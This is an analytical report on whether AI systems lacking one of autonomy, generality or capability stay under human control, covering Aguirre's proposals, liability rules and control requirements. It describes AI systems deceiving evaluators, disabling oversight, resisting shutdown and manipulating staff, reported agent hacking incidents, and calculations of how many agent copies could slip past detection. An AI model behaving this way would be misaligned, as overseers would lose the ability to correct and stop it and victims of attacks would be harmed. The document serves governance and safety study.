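# Does removing autonomy, generality or superhuman capability keep an AI system under human control?

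## The three properties and the proposals built on them

In AI governance, the autonomy–generality–intelligence (A-G-I) scheme sorts AI systems by three properties. Autonomy is the ability to carry out many-step tasks or consequential actions without significant human oversight. Generality is a wide scope of application, including tasks the system wasn't specifically trained for and the ability to learn new ones. Capability, which the original texts call "intelligence", is how well a system performs its tasks compared with human experts. The abbreviation is a play on AGI, which usually stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do most human intellectual work. Proposals that use the scheme put their heaviest rules on systems with high levels of all three properties (the triple combination) and lighter rules on systems with any two (a permitted pair).

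There are three such pairs, each with a different argument for leniency, so evidence for one argument does little to support the others. A weak general agent acts on its own across many kinds of work but performs below human experts, so people could presumably overpower it. A narrow superhuman agent acts on its own and outperforms every human, but only within a fixed domain, which should make it predictable and keep it confined. A passive general system outperforms experts in most fields but only supplies answers or plans, leaving people to take every action.

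The scheme took its present form in two documents from early 2025. On 6 February, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published a short set of rules called *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). A month later, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, released the long essay *Keep the Future Human*. It reworks an argument from his *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024), which relied on only two of the properties. Aguirre presents *Keep the Future Human* as his own opinion, compatible with the institute's position but not a statement of it.

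According to both documents, the danger would be greatest in a machine with all three properties, a combination that so far only humans have. The Future of Life Institute argues that such a machine could broadly match or exceed human ability, deceive people, make long-term plans and pursue goals by itself, and that by default those goals would include staying in existence and acquiring resources. Its owners could also speed it up and copy it, which would give it advantages that no individual human has.

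### What counts as strong

The rules require a yes-or-no answer for each property, and an appendix to the 2025 essay gives the tests. Aguirre defines a system as strong in autonomy if it can perform many-step tasks, or take complex actions that matter in the real world, without significant human oversight or intervention. Self-driving cars, robots and financial trading bots meet this definition, but image classifiers and GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, do not. His definition also covers systems that people could easily make perform such tasks, which the institute's otherwise nearly identical definition does not mention. Choosing its own moves apparently does not make a system strong in autonomy. Aguirre lists AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, among the systems that are capable but narrow and very controllable, presumably because its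 moves change nothing outside the game.

Strong generality combines a wide scope, success at tasks the model wasn't deliberately trained for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, but image generators, self-driving cars and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, do not. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and a set of Atari video games without being told the rules, is a more surprising example. It only plays games, and its makers trained it afresh for each one, so if it counts as strongly general, the boundary with narrow systems is fairly loose.

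Strong capability means matching human experts on the tasks that the model does best and, for a general model, doing so across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, MuZero and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 meet this standard, but GPT-4 and Apple's voice assistant Siri do not. The standard is lower than the word "superhuman" suggests. Aguirre sets a higher standard for what he calls "full" AGI, a system that can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. He points out that no single person meets that standard, only a large collection of experts together.

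### The three circles

The essay draws the scheme as three overlapping circles, one for each property, with the zone of greatest power and risk in the middle. Systems in only one circle are the least troublesome. Aguirre's examples are a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous), a small language model (general) and AlphaGo (capable).

The permitted pairs are the three regions where exactly two circles overlap. For the weak general agent, he suggests a trustworthy but limited personal assistant. For the autonomous and narrow pair, he gives the self-driving car, which is a modest example because it only has to drive as well as a competent human, not better than every human. For the passive pair, the essay names no product but describes "oracles", general systems that answer questions. The Future of Life Institute implies that o3 is an example, since it lists the model under two properties for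 reasoning at human level while "still being very general". GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, was general but reasoned poorly, so it counts as strong in one property, as does AlphaFold.

In the essay, Aguirre uses the term Tool AI for systems outside the centre, meaning AI that remains a controllable instrument of its users and does not replace them. (The Future of Life Institute uses the term for any system that people can control with a degree of assurance that matches its risk, wherever it lies in the diagram.) He encourages companies to keep building such tools, but he does not call two-property systems safe. Compared with systems in a single circle, he writes, they "have wider application but higher risk and will require major efforts to manage". He claims only that tools are not inherently unsafe, and likens them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. He adds in a footnote that staying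 out of the centre is harder than it looks, because pushing one property very far tends to raise the others.

### What "allow" means

Both documents still set requirements for systems with a permitted pair of properties. Each assigns a risk tier based on how many of the properties a system has in strong form, with a fifth tier based on computing power alone. Computing power is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers of limited precision. The table also uses two terms from safety engineering. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level, and red-teaming is an organised attempt to make a system misbehave before it is released to the public.

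| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment: Future of Life Institute | Before deployment: Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities, with red-teaming | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case for national authorities to approve |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the developer's national authority | A company assessment that bounds the risk of major harm below an authorised level, for authorities to approve | A safety case with the same kind of bound, plus independent audits with red-teaming, for authorities to approve |
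| RT-3 | Strong in all three | The authority's prior approval of a safety and security plan | Formal verification of required specifications, among them controllability and a kill-switch that nobody can remove | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus required specifications, among them a permanent kill-switch and alignment with human values |
| RT-4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation | Prohibition until an international agreement lifts the cap | The same | The same |

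For a system with two of the properties, both documents require registration and, most importantly, a bound on the risk of major harm. The Future of Life Institute calls this bound a quantitative guarantee and compares it with the rule for American nuclear power plants, whose operators must show an annual meltdown risk of less than one in a million. Aguirre also wants a number, with "a reason to believe that number", and adds independent audits in which some testers can inspect the model's internals. The institute's table lists such audits one tier lower but doesn't repeat them at RT-2, possibly because it intends the requirements to accumulate.

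The institute and the essay differ more on systems that combine all three properties. The institute demands mathematical proof that such a system is controllable, including proof that it will never resist being turned off. The essay's table lists a safety case with a guaranteed bound as the requirement, although the body of the essay also expresses hope for formal proof.

So the scheme "allows" a system with any two of the properties only on conditions, and the conditions at RT-2 are severe. The Future of Life Institute refers to "many promising approaches" to producing the required numbers, but a nuclear engineer can offer a regulator considerably more than that. If a developer could not produce a credible bound, the system would stay off the market even though it lacked one of the properties. This would apply to o3 under the institute's own classification.

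Neither table bans the triple combination outright, and a developer who met the RT-3 requirements could deploy it. Aguirre nonetheless describes his package as a prohibition on full AGI and superintelligence, because he expects that nobody could meet such requirements soon and because the computing caps would still apply to anyone who did. The caps apply to every system, so one with a permitted pair of properties is also forbidden if it exceeds them. He set the training cap above the total computation used to train any model that existed when he wrote. The operation cap is also generous, at around a hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips, based on his rough figure of a thousand chips for 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

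Counting properties has a weakness, which he partly concedes. The count would place a narrow, passive AI system with expert knowledge of virology in RT-1, because it is strong only in capability, but he thinks it should probably go higher. He would also give no exemption to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and would have assessors assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. The count also treats the three permitted pairs alike. A household assistant, a self-driving car and an oracle with the knowledge of a whole university all fall in RT-2, and the differences between them are left to be addressed in each system's safety case.

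In a footnote, Aguirre also endorses a stricter plan, *A Narrow Path*, which would channel all frontier development through a single international body and rely on categorical prohibitions. He notes that it would take even more political will and coordination than his own proposal.

### Liability and the safe harbours

Regulation takes years (the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half from proposal to entry into force), so the essay proposes a faster instrument alongside it, legal liability. Legislation would declare creating and operating a highly autonomous, general and capable system an "abnormally dangerous" activity. Developers would then be strictly liable, meaning they would answer for harm even if nobody could prove negligence. Liability would also be joint and several, so every party responsible for the product would be liable and they would settle the shares among themselves.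 Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and courts could order a halt to activities that endanger the public.

Aguirre wants to go beyond ordinary fault-based liability because fault is hard to trace in a system that many firms contributed to and nobody fully understands, and because a lawsuit that ends years later in an affordable fine deters no one. He cites as precedent the transport of explosives, poisons and radioactive waste, for which the law already imposes strict liability. He hopes that companies facing strict liability will not build full AGI until they can make it controllable.

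Permitted pairs escape through safe harbours, legal rules that spare a developer the stricter liability if the system meets stated conditions. Any one of five will do. The system may be small, with computation at least ten times below the caps, or it may come with a guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable. The remaining three each correspond to a missing property:

- A "weak" system performs, roughly, below human expert level at the tasks for which its makers intend it.
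- A "narrow" system has a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks and operations, and its makers designed and trained it specifically for them.
- A "passive" system has very little ability, even after modest modification, to take actions or perform complex multi-step tasks without direct human involvement and control.

The liability definitions differ slightly from the tests for the tiers. The tier test for capability is based on the tasks a model does best, whereas "weak" is based on the tasks its makers intend it to do. A general assistant sold for clerical work, at which it is mediocre, could therefore be weak for liability purposes but strong for the tiers if it matched experts over a broad range of other work. Only the definition of "passive" takes modification into account, so a system can count as weak even if better tools or further training would make it much more capable.

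Aguirre leaves much of this to others. He wants consortia of companies to work with non-governmental organisations and government agencies on standards that define the three words precisely. A developer who claims that a system is weak, narrow or passive must prepare a safety case, and an agency or an auditor it has accredited must approve it. The exception is the computing safe harbour, which requires only credible estimates. A developer who qualifies for a safe harbour returns to ordinary liability, under which victims can still sue for negligence, and a self-driving car remains subject to all existing regulation that applies to it. Once a licensing regime exists, compliance with it would become the safe harbour.

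### From two properties to three

The 2024 version of the argument drew its line in a different place. What Aguirre then wanted to keep behind a closed gate was superhuman general-purpose AI, meaning systems better than people across nearly all cognitive tasks. He stressed that generality and capability are distinct and located the danger in their conjunction. The remedy was a hard limit on computation, and he suggested that about 10²⁵ FLOP of training might mark the passage from human-competitive to superhuman performance. (The cap of 2025 is a hundred times higher.)

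The 2024 text does include agency, in a table of fourteen human abilities that the models of the day had weakly or not at all. He gave a 90% chance that combining known techniques in known ways would bring it up to human level. He expected the systems he feared to acquire autonomy, but he did not yet use it to decide which systems to fear. It had become the third criterion by February 2025, when it appeared in the institute's standards, and it is also in the rewritten essay of March.

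Adding autonomy as a third property changed how the proposal treats a superhuman general model that only answers questions. The 2024 essay ruled such a model out, while the 2025 essay permits it because it has only two of the three properties, and expects "huge utility" from it. In 2024, Aguirre had written that it was "disingenuous" to call such a model's output "advice" when the model is far more powerful than the person it advises, who cannot really understand the basis of its recommendations. The 2025 essay still uses the earlier two-property standard when it defines full AGI as superhuman general-purpose AI, without mentioning autonomy.

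### The Singapore Consensus

The idea has since spread beyond the people who proposed it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 conference where more than a hundred participants from 11 countries discussed what safety researchers should work on. Its glossary includes the concepts the scheme uses. It defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals and narrow intelligence as that ability within one domain, such as chess, and it treats AGI as implying high autonomy.

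The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), names the three properties. It includes techniques for limiting a system's autonomy, generality or intelligence, with a lawn mower and a self-driving car as examples, and describes systems with all three properties as the hardest to control. Its more than 100 contributors come from 13 countries and include employees of leading AI developers and government safety institutes.

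This support is broad but less independent than it looks. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, whom Aguirre thanks for comments on his essay, helped plan and write the first edition of the *Singapore Consensus* and sat on the steering committee of the second. The 2026 edition also describes itself as a statement of research priorities and not a policy document, so it supports research into removing a property but does not endorse the legal claim that two-property systems deserve lighter treatment. It reports that AI agents are becoming "increasingly autonomous, capable, and widely applicable", so all three properties are increasing together in the same products. Its companion report on agents lists ten principles for managing them, including least privilege (giving an agent no more access than its task needs), interruptibility and human oversight.

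## What control means and what the two-property claim asserts

The argument for permitting systems with two of the three properties is that people can control them. Aguirre writes in *Keep the Future Human* that such control means people stay centrally involved and do not delegate key decisions, and whatever the system does on its own stays within guaranteed limits. Later in 2025, he defined control in more detail in a paper arguing that people could not control a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability in every field.

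### Five requirements

Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) is about "meaningful human control". According to the reference entry *Meaningful human control*, the phrase comes from debates over lethal autonomous weapons and whether machines may make life-or-death decisions. Aguirre breaks it down into five requirements, which in plain terms are:

- Comprehensibility: people can understand what the system is doing and why.
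- Goal modification: people can change what it is trying to achieve.
- Behavioural boundaries: people can set limits that it stays within.
- Decision override: people can overrule a particular decision.
- Emergency shutdown: people can stop it altogether.

Control differs from alignment, which is roughly a system's tendency to do what people want. A guard can control a prisoner who wishes him harm, and a loyal friend can do what we want without being under our control. Aguirre complains that people often confuse the two, and argues that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would be beyond control because it would think too fast and too deeply for anyone to direct. He compares the person supposedly in charge to a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the company's pace, so that more than two weeks pass at the company during the executive's eight-hour night. Import AI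 (2025), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, calls the analogy "quite persuasive" and describes how the staff would develop well-meaning ways of working around their boss.

Other definitions add details that the five requirements leave out. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, interruptibility includes the ability to override an agent, shut it down and reverse its actions, since stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. The agent must also be unable to tamper with these mechanisms, so developers should build them outside its reasoning process. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) discusses corrigibility, which requires an agent to follow its overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. Without the condition about influence, an agent could talk a person out of using a working off switch.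 The paper defines a formal version of corrigibility, "shutdown instructability", and shows that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, continued human autonomy and no harm to the user.

A right to intervene is also of little use without the practical ability to do so. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the activity. An organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way of running essential services without it. Aguirre similarly warns that people may one day be no more able to turn off their AI systems than to turn off the internet. Control therefore depends on the arrangements around a machine as well as on the machine itself, and removing autonomy, generality or capability changes only the machine.

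### A number and a reason to believe it

All five requirements can be met to different degrees. A shutdown switch might work almost every time, and a boundary might hold except in unusual conditions. So Aguirre wants a guarantee to consist of a probability and a reason to believe it. He takes the idea from other safety-critical fields, where engineers calculate and publish figures such as the mean time between failures.

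The probability has to cover the whole period of use. Aguirre, discussing how reliable people are, points out that a 20-step task has only about an even chance of success if each step is 97% reliable. Likewise, if a shutdown mechanism worked 97% of the time and its failures were independent, it would have about a 46% chance (1 − 0.97²⁰) of failing at least once in 20 uses.

A mathematical proof would be the best reason to believe a number. Aguirre hopes that developers will write programs with properties such as allowing a human to shut them down, and formally prove that those properties hold. At present this works for quite short programs and simple properties. Tegmark relies on the same idea. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reports his proposal that people write the specifications for a tool, and a powerful but untrusted AI then builds the tool and proves that it meets them.

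If we had proofs like these, it would matter much less whether a system lacked one of the three properties. The arguments about missing properties are useful mainly because no such proofs exist yet for advanced AI. Each argument gives a substitute reason to believe that the probability of losing control is low, but none gives a figure for that probability.

### What follows from the danger of all three together

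Let A, G and C stand for high autonomy, generality and capability. The warning about the triple combination has the form "if A and G and C, then people cannot control the system". The two-property claim has the form "if any one of A, G and C is missing, then people can control the system".

The two-property claim does not follow from the warning. A drink that contains three poisons will kill, but that doesn't make it safe to leave one of them out, because the other two may be enough. Someone who wants to establish the claim has to show three separate things:

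1. People can control a system with A and G but not C.
2. People can control a system with A and C but not G.
3. People can control a system with G and C but not A.

A single argument would cover all three cases if it showed that each property is necessary for losing control. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* applies this reasoning to deliberate takeovers. On its assumptions, a rational AI would attempt a takeover only if it saw a realistic chance of success, so removing that chance would prevent the attempt. But the slow executive loses control without a takeover attempt. Aguirre also reports that even "relatively 'passive'" systems have, under test conditions, deceived evaluators and tried to disable oversight or avoid shutdown. A system that tries to copy itself must have some means of acting, so he is using "passive" loosely, but he evidently doesn't think such behaviour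 requires high autonomy.

His three reasons in *Control Inversion* for thinking superintelligence uncontrollable don't all depend on the same properties either. First, people would be in a contest with something faster, more strategic and more capable than themselves. Second, the gap in speed and complexity would make control meaningless even if the system were willing to obey. Third, competition and economic pressure would lead people to delegate more and more. Low capability would mostly remove the first two problems. Low autonomy would leave much of the second, because a person who cannot follow a superhuman adviser's reasoning is in trouble even if the adviser never acts. The pressure to delegate comes from people and markets and applies to all three permitted pairs.

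The arguments in *Control Inversion* are about superintelligence, but a system counts as strong in all three properties once it roughly matches human experts. The warning therefore also depends on Aguirre's argument that expert-level systems would soon lead to superintelligence, through competition and through AI systems improving themselves.

The three properties may not deserve equal weight. In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre writes that AI absorbs power as it becomes more intelligent, general "and especially autonomous". The title of Clearer Thinking's 2025 podcast interview with him, *AI: Autonomous or controllable? Pick one*, contrasts control with autonomy alone. But the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, an interview about a later series of his essays, emphasises "purpose-built" tools, which is closer to calling for narrow AI.

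### How strongly the proponents make the claim

Aguirre and his colleagues rarely state the two-property claim outright. The Future of Life Institute writes that systems become more unpredictable and risky as the three properties converge. The campaign website Keep the Future Human opposes building systems with all three until developers can guarantee that the systems are secure, which leaves open how safe a system with two would be. In March 2025, Aguirre called tools "(probably, in principle) manageable", given enough will and coordination and as long as they remained comparable in power to the most advanced systems of that time. His assurance therefore doesn't automatically extend to later systems.

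The liability rules depend on a stronger version of the claim. A developer who qualifies for a safe harbour because its system is weak, narrow or passive would not also have to show that people can control it, so the law would in effect treat the missing property as sufficient evidence of control. The risk tiers depend less on the claim, because a developer with a two-property system must still put a bound on the risk of major harm.

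### The three arguments, premise by premise

No text by Aguirre, Tegmark or the Future of Life Institute appears to set out all three arguments in full. The closest is a passage on liability in *Keep the Future Human*, which briefly describes each kind of system but does not explain why people could control it. In the lists below, "source" marks a premise that Aguirre states in some form, and "reconstruction" marks one that the argument seems to need.

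The argument from superior force is about weak general agents:

1. The system performs below human experts at its intended tasks (source).
2. People already keep other intelligent, independent people more or less under control (source).
3. The system is also weak at the skills that would decide a conflict with people, such as deception, hacking and planning (reconstruction).
4. People notice harmful behaviour while they can still stop it (reconstruction).
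5. The system's speed and the number of its copies do not make up for its lack of skill (reconstruction).
6. Therefore, people can overrule it or shut it down.

Aguirre uses the comparison with people to suggest that even expert-level autonomous systems "could be manageable", which goes further than the safe harbour for weak systems. But he adds that AI would not stay at that level. Premise 5 is also doubtful without the caps on computation, because owners can speed up and copy an AI system. His example of a weak general agent is an assistant that is "trustworthy" as well as limited. People would have little reason to overpower a trustworthy assistant, so the example doesn't test the argument very well.

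The argument from confinement is about narrow superhuman agents:

1. A narrow system is predictable in its scope and in the kinds of things it does, even when its results are not (source).
2. The system is as narrow in use as it was in training (reconstruction).
3. Its domain gives it no means of deceiving its operators or interfering with its off switch (reconstruction).
4. The worst outcome within the domain is tolerable (reconstruction).
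5. Therefore, it stays within its boundaries and does not resist people who want to stop it.

Aguirre gives the example of a chess program that makes moves no human could predict but only plays chess. He adds that predictable scope and behaviour are "just another way to define narrow AI". This makes premise 1 true by definition, so the difficulty is in showing that a particular product is narrow. If a product unexpectedly did something outside its domain, it was never narrow in this sense, and its developer was wrong to think it was. The chess example also makes premise 4 look easier to establish than it is. A trading system could stay within its market and still cause enormous losses there.

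The argument from human decision is about passive general systems:

1. The system provides information and people take the actions (source).
2. People do not delegate key decisions to it (source).
3. Whoever decides has enough time and understanding to judge the advice (reconstruction).
4. That person can afford to refuse it (reconstruction).
5. The system does not manipulate the person's judgement (reconstruction).
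6. Therefore, none of its plans takes effect unless a person has genuinely chosen it.

Aguirre himself has doubts about the human part. He imagines an executive whose AI aide repeatedly gives good advice, and asks when the executive's role will shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the same problem, in which someone approves a decision they cannot evaluate.

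All three arguments also assume that the missing property stays missing and that nobody connects the system to others that supply it.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) lists three conditions that could explain why a superintelligent agent might accept correction and shutdown. The agent may truly value accepting constraints, its architecture may make them impossible to evade, or it may lack the capability to evade them. (The agent might also conclude by its own reasoning that keeping people's trust is worthwhile.) A superintelligence by definition has that capability, but a system might lack it if it is weak, or if it is narrow and knows nothing outside its domain. A passive general system could be capable of evading constraints, so its safety would depend on an architecture that keeps it from acting. The paper finds no demonstrated architectural solution for superintelligence.

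### What each argument would secure

The table compares the three arguments with the five requirements, assuming every premise is true. The ratings are this report's own analysis and do not come from Aguirre or the other sources.

| Requirement | Superior force (weak general agent) | Confinement (narrow superhuman agent) | Human decision (passive general system) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | Partly: experts can check work below their own standard | Partly: people know what kind of thing it will do, but not why it makes a given choice | Partly: people understand enough to judge the advice, but perhaps not how the system reached it |
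| Goal modification | Partly: people can stop it and retrain it | Partly: it will not resist retraining, but retraining may not produce the intended goal | Partly: each request sets a new task, but tendencies from training remain |
| Behavioural boundaries | Partly: people can end a violation but may not prevent it | Yes | Partly: it cannot act, but nothing limits what it recommends |
| Decision override | Yes, if people notice in time | No: it may act before anyone can judge the decision | Yes |
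| Emergency shutdown | Yes | Partly: it will not resist, but someone must have built a way to stop it | Yes |

None of the arguments shows that all five requirements are met. That may be too high a standard, since Aguirre wrote the requirements with superintelligence in mind. Most drivers don't understand how their engine works, and people may not need to understand a weak agent if they can reliably stop it. Relying on the ability to stop an agent is reasonable when the harm is reversible, but it fails when serious damage can occur before anyone notices.

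*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) distinguishes control, which aims to prevent failures, from oversight, which often detects and corrects them. By that standard, superior force is mostly oversight, because people use it after something has gone wrong. A weak general agent would still need preventive limits, such as restricted permissions. People would need a way to quickly override a narrow superhuman agent's decisions, and some independent check on a passive general system's advice. A developer could add any of these safeguards, but removing autonomy, generality or superhuman capability doesn't by itself provide them.

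### Loss of control and misuse

A system can meet all five requirements and still be dangerous because of the person who controls it. One example is the expert virology system that Aguirre would move to a higher risk tier. It is narrow and passive, so it stays within its field and takes no action, and its user can switch it off at any time. The danger is that it would help a user who wants to cause an epidemic.

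An AI system's obedience makes this kind of harm easier. Aguirre notes that a wealthy person could already hire chemists to develop a new chemical weapon, but would have trouble assembling the team and persuading them to take part. A capable and loyal AI system would remove both obstacles. He thinks improved versions of current safeguards may be enough to prevent this if developers manage access responsibly. He does not think this holds for open-weight models, because their users can remove the safeguards. Safeguards work by making the system less obedient to its user, so they give the developer more control and the user less.

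The two-property claim is about losing control, so misuse doesn't refute it. Misuse does show that a system can be unsafe even when somebody controls it. One way to distinguish misuse from loss of control is to ask whether the person in charge chose the outcome. A malicious user who carries out an attack with the virology system's help chose it, so that is misuse. But if an honest scientist follows the system's advice and has no way to see that the advice is dangerous, people have lost control of the result even though the system never acted.

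### A different "pick two"

The two-property claim is easy to confuse with another "pick two" idea, a conjecture from online discussions of AI alignment that an AI system can fully excel at any two of generality, agency and alignment only by compromising on the third. A general and agentic system would be hard to align, a general and aligned system would have to limit its agency, and an agentic and aligned system would have to remain narrow.

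This trilemma is about what developers can achieve. They would like all three qualities, since alignment is desirable, and better alignment methods might eventually let them achieve all three. By contrast, Aguirre thinks developers probably can combine autonomy, generality and capability, and wants the law to stop them from doing so until they can guarantee control.

The two ideas agree about passive general systems and narrow agents, which the trilemma treats as ways to keep AI aligned. They differ about agents that are both autonomous and general, which are the systems the trilemma identifies as hard to align. Low capability gets only a passing mention there as something that might help. Aguirre's scheme permits these agents when they are weak, on the assumption that people could stop a misaligned one. Someone who accepted the trilemma would therefore have a reason to permit two of the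 three pairs, but would still need the argument from superior force to permit weak general agents.

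## Weak general agents: can people overpower them?

The argument for permitting weak general agents rests on Aguirre's comparison of them with clever, independent people, who are "more-or-less manageable". He adds in a footnote that getting people to behave is even harder than aligning AI. If society copes with people, it should be able to cope with software less skilled than human experts. The argument is worth testing on the assumption that the agents stay weak.

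### The comparison with managing people

Societies control people without reading their minds or making all of them good. An employer gives a new clerk a small spending limit, has someone else check the accounts, and dismisses the clerk if money goes missing. Police and courts deal with people whom employers can't handle.

An AI agent is in some ways easier to manage than a clerk. It runs on computers that other people own, and its operators can record everything it does, test it in the same situation a thousand times, and undo changes that make it worse. Aguirre also describes the language models of early 2025 as being in "something of a sweet spot", because they had enough common sense to understand what people wanted but were not clever enough to plan elaborate deceptions. An agent that stayed in that range would rarely pose a serious challenge to human control, and if it did, an expert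 who looked closely could probably see through the attempt.

The comparison with people has limits, because people are manageable for reasons that have little to do with their skill. A person has one body, needs sleep, and usually wants to avoid prison and the disapproval of others. It's unclear what would deter a program in the same way. A program, unlike a person, can also be copied, so a single dishonest one could become thousands.

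Individuals are also easier to manage than organisations. Aguirre points out that companies pursuing profit may seek political power to weaken regulation, keep secrets from the public, and undermine research that shows the harm they do. Yet each employee of such a company may be manageable individually. The words "more-or-less" also matter, since societies tolerate some theft and fraud, partly because a single offender can usually do only limited damage.

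People can overpower weak agents only if the agents lose conflicts with people and somebody notices misconduct in time. Many weak agents together must also be less dangerous than one strong agent, and people must be able to bear the consequences of switching the agents off.

### Winning an encounter and winning the contest

Karl von Wendt, a German novelist who also writes about the risks of AI, argued in 2022 that an AI system could escape human control without being superhuman in every respect. He describes a conflict between an AI and people as a game. The AI wins if it brings about the state of the world it is pursuing, even though people who want a different one try to correct it or turn it off. To win, it only needs enough skill and knowledge to beat the opponents it faces in that situation. Being able to manipulate people could be very useful, while being able to move around in physical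 space or use tools might hardly matter.

This exposes a gap in the legal definition of a weak system, which compares the system with human experts at the tasks its makers intend it to do. In a conflict, the system may face someone who isn't an expert, at a task it wasn't intended to do. For example, a purchasing assistant that negotiates worse than any professional buyer might ask a tired clerk to approve an unusual payment. It could succeed despite being bad at purchasing if it were persuasive enough to overcome the clerk's caution. Aguirre lists more effective scams and phishing among the risks from machines that pass for people, and a scam works if it fools its victim, even if a fraud investigator would have recognised it.

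AI systems are also unevenly skilled. Aguirre notes that existing systems can speak 50 languages, have some expertise in every academic subject and write about ten times as fast as a person. A system with those advantages could still be below expert level at its job.

But von Wendt's argument implies only that an agent needs less capability to become uncontrollable, and doesn't show that a weak agent would have enough. By his own definition, an AI is uncontrollable if it can get around nearly all the measures that people take to correct or restrict it. Fooling the clerk defeats one such measure. The company can still call in a specialist, cancel the assistant's access to the bank account or shut down the server. To overcome all of these, the agent would need an accurate picture of the world, a workable plan and the ability to adapt the plan as people responded. It would also need what von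 Wendt, borrowing a term from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, calls strategic awareness, which means recognising that it is itself part of its plan. If it did any of these poorly, a long campaign would probably fail. People also choose in advance what money, tools and accounts the agent has.

Weak agents would probably win some encounters with people but lose most drawn-out contests. A single weak agent therefore probably could not take over anything important. It could still do lasting harm, because one encounter can be enough to send money abroad or delete records that nobody backed up. To find out whether an agent is weak enough for people to overpower, a regulator would have to test it at persuasion, deception and hacking, as well as at the work it is sold for.

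### Noticing in time

People can't use their superior strength against an agent if they don't know that anything is wrong. The best evidence comes from incidents at OpenAI in 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, a large group of the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found on 20 July that its own agents had likely carried out the attack, and it then moved to contain them.

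OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. The victim noticed the attack sooner but had no control over the agents. Noticing misconduct helps people overpower an agent only if someone who can stop the agent learns of it.

*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported other incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites during the summer. OpenAI had publicly disclosed the incidents by 25 September but may have noticed them much earlier.

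The agents in these incidents were not weak. Those that attacked Hugging Face were skilled enough to break into its systems. The incidents therefore give evidence about detection and about large numbers of agents, but little evidence about what a weak agent could do.

A weak agent would probably be easier to catch in some respects, because it would fail more often, and a failed attempt gives people a warning that a successful one may not. However, it would also make more honest mistakes, which could make deliberate misconduct hard to pick out. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 honest mistakes for every deliberate attempt at harm, and a monitoring system flags 90% of the harmful attempts and 5% of the mistakes. The system would raise about 56 false alerts for each real one, and the staff reading them might well stop paying attention.

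The faster an agent works, the more it can do during any delay. An agent that worked at ten times human speed would do the equivalent of 90 days' human work in nine days. Aguirre proposes two features of computer chips that could help. One would prevent a model from running faster than a set limit. The other would license a model to perform only a small amount of computation at a time, so that it would stop by default unless someone renewed the licence. People would still need to notice misconduct, though, because an operator who thought all was well would presumably keep renewing it.

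### Many tries by many copies

A weak agent usually fails at difficult tasks, but if many copies try, at least one may succeed. Suppose each attempt at some harmful act has a 1% chance of success. The probability that 300 independent attempts all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one success is about 95%.

Detection changes the result considerably. Suppose that the attempts happen one after another, that people have a 10% chance of detecting each one whether or not it succeeds, and that a detection stops all the copies at once. The process can then end in success or in detection. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that people detect it. The probability that any given attempt ends the process is

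*p* + *d* − *pd* = 0.01 + 0.10 − 0.001 = 0.109,

where the last term avoids counting an attempt twice if it both succeeds and sets off the alarm. The probability of a success no later than the first detection is therefore

*p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*) = 0.01 / 0.109 ≈ 9%.

Having 300 copies hardly matters any more, because detection comes after ten attempts on average. The probability of a success now depends mainly on how the chance of success on each attempt compares with the chance of detection. If the chance of detection were 1%, the same as the chance of success, the probability of a success would be about 50%.

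These numbers are purely illustrative, and nobody has measured *p* or *d* for a real population of weak agents. They are useful for seeing which assumptions the result depends on:

| Assumptions | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 300 independent attempts, no detection | 95% |
| 10% chance of detecting each attempt; all copies stop at once | 9% |
| The same, but the copies make 20 more attempts before they stop | 26% |
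| The same, but the copies make 100 more attempts before they stop | 67% |
| 10% chance of detection, but all 300 attempts happen at the same moment | 95% |
| The monitor always catches one method in ten and always misses the other nine; all copies use the same method | 86% |
| No detection, but all copies succeed or fail together | 1% |

The reassuring 9% figure depends heavily on people responding immediately. Even a reliable alarm does little good if the copies can finish their attempts before anyone reacts, and a delay of days could give them time for a great many.

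The last two rows are about correlated errors. Copies of a model have the same weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), so they tend to make the same mistakes. If one copy fails at a harmful act, the others may all fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, either all 300 attempts succeed or none does, and the chance that any succeeds falls from 95% to 1%.

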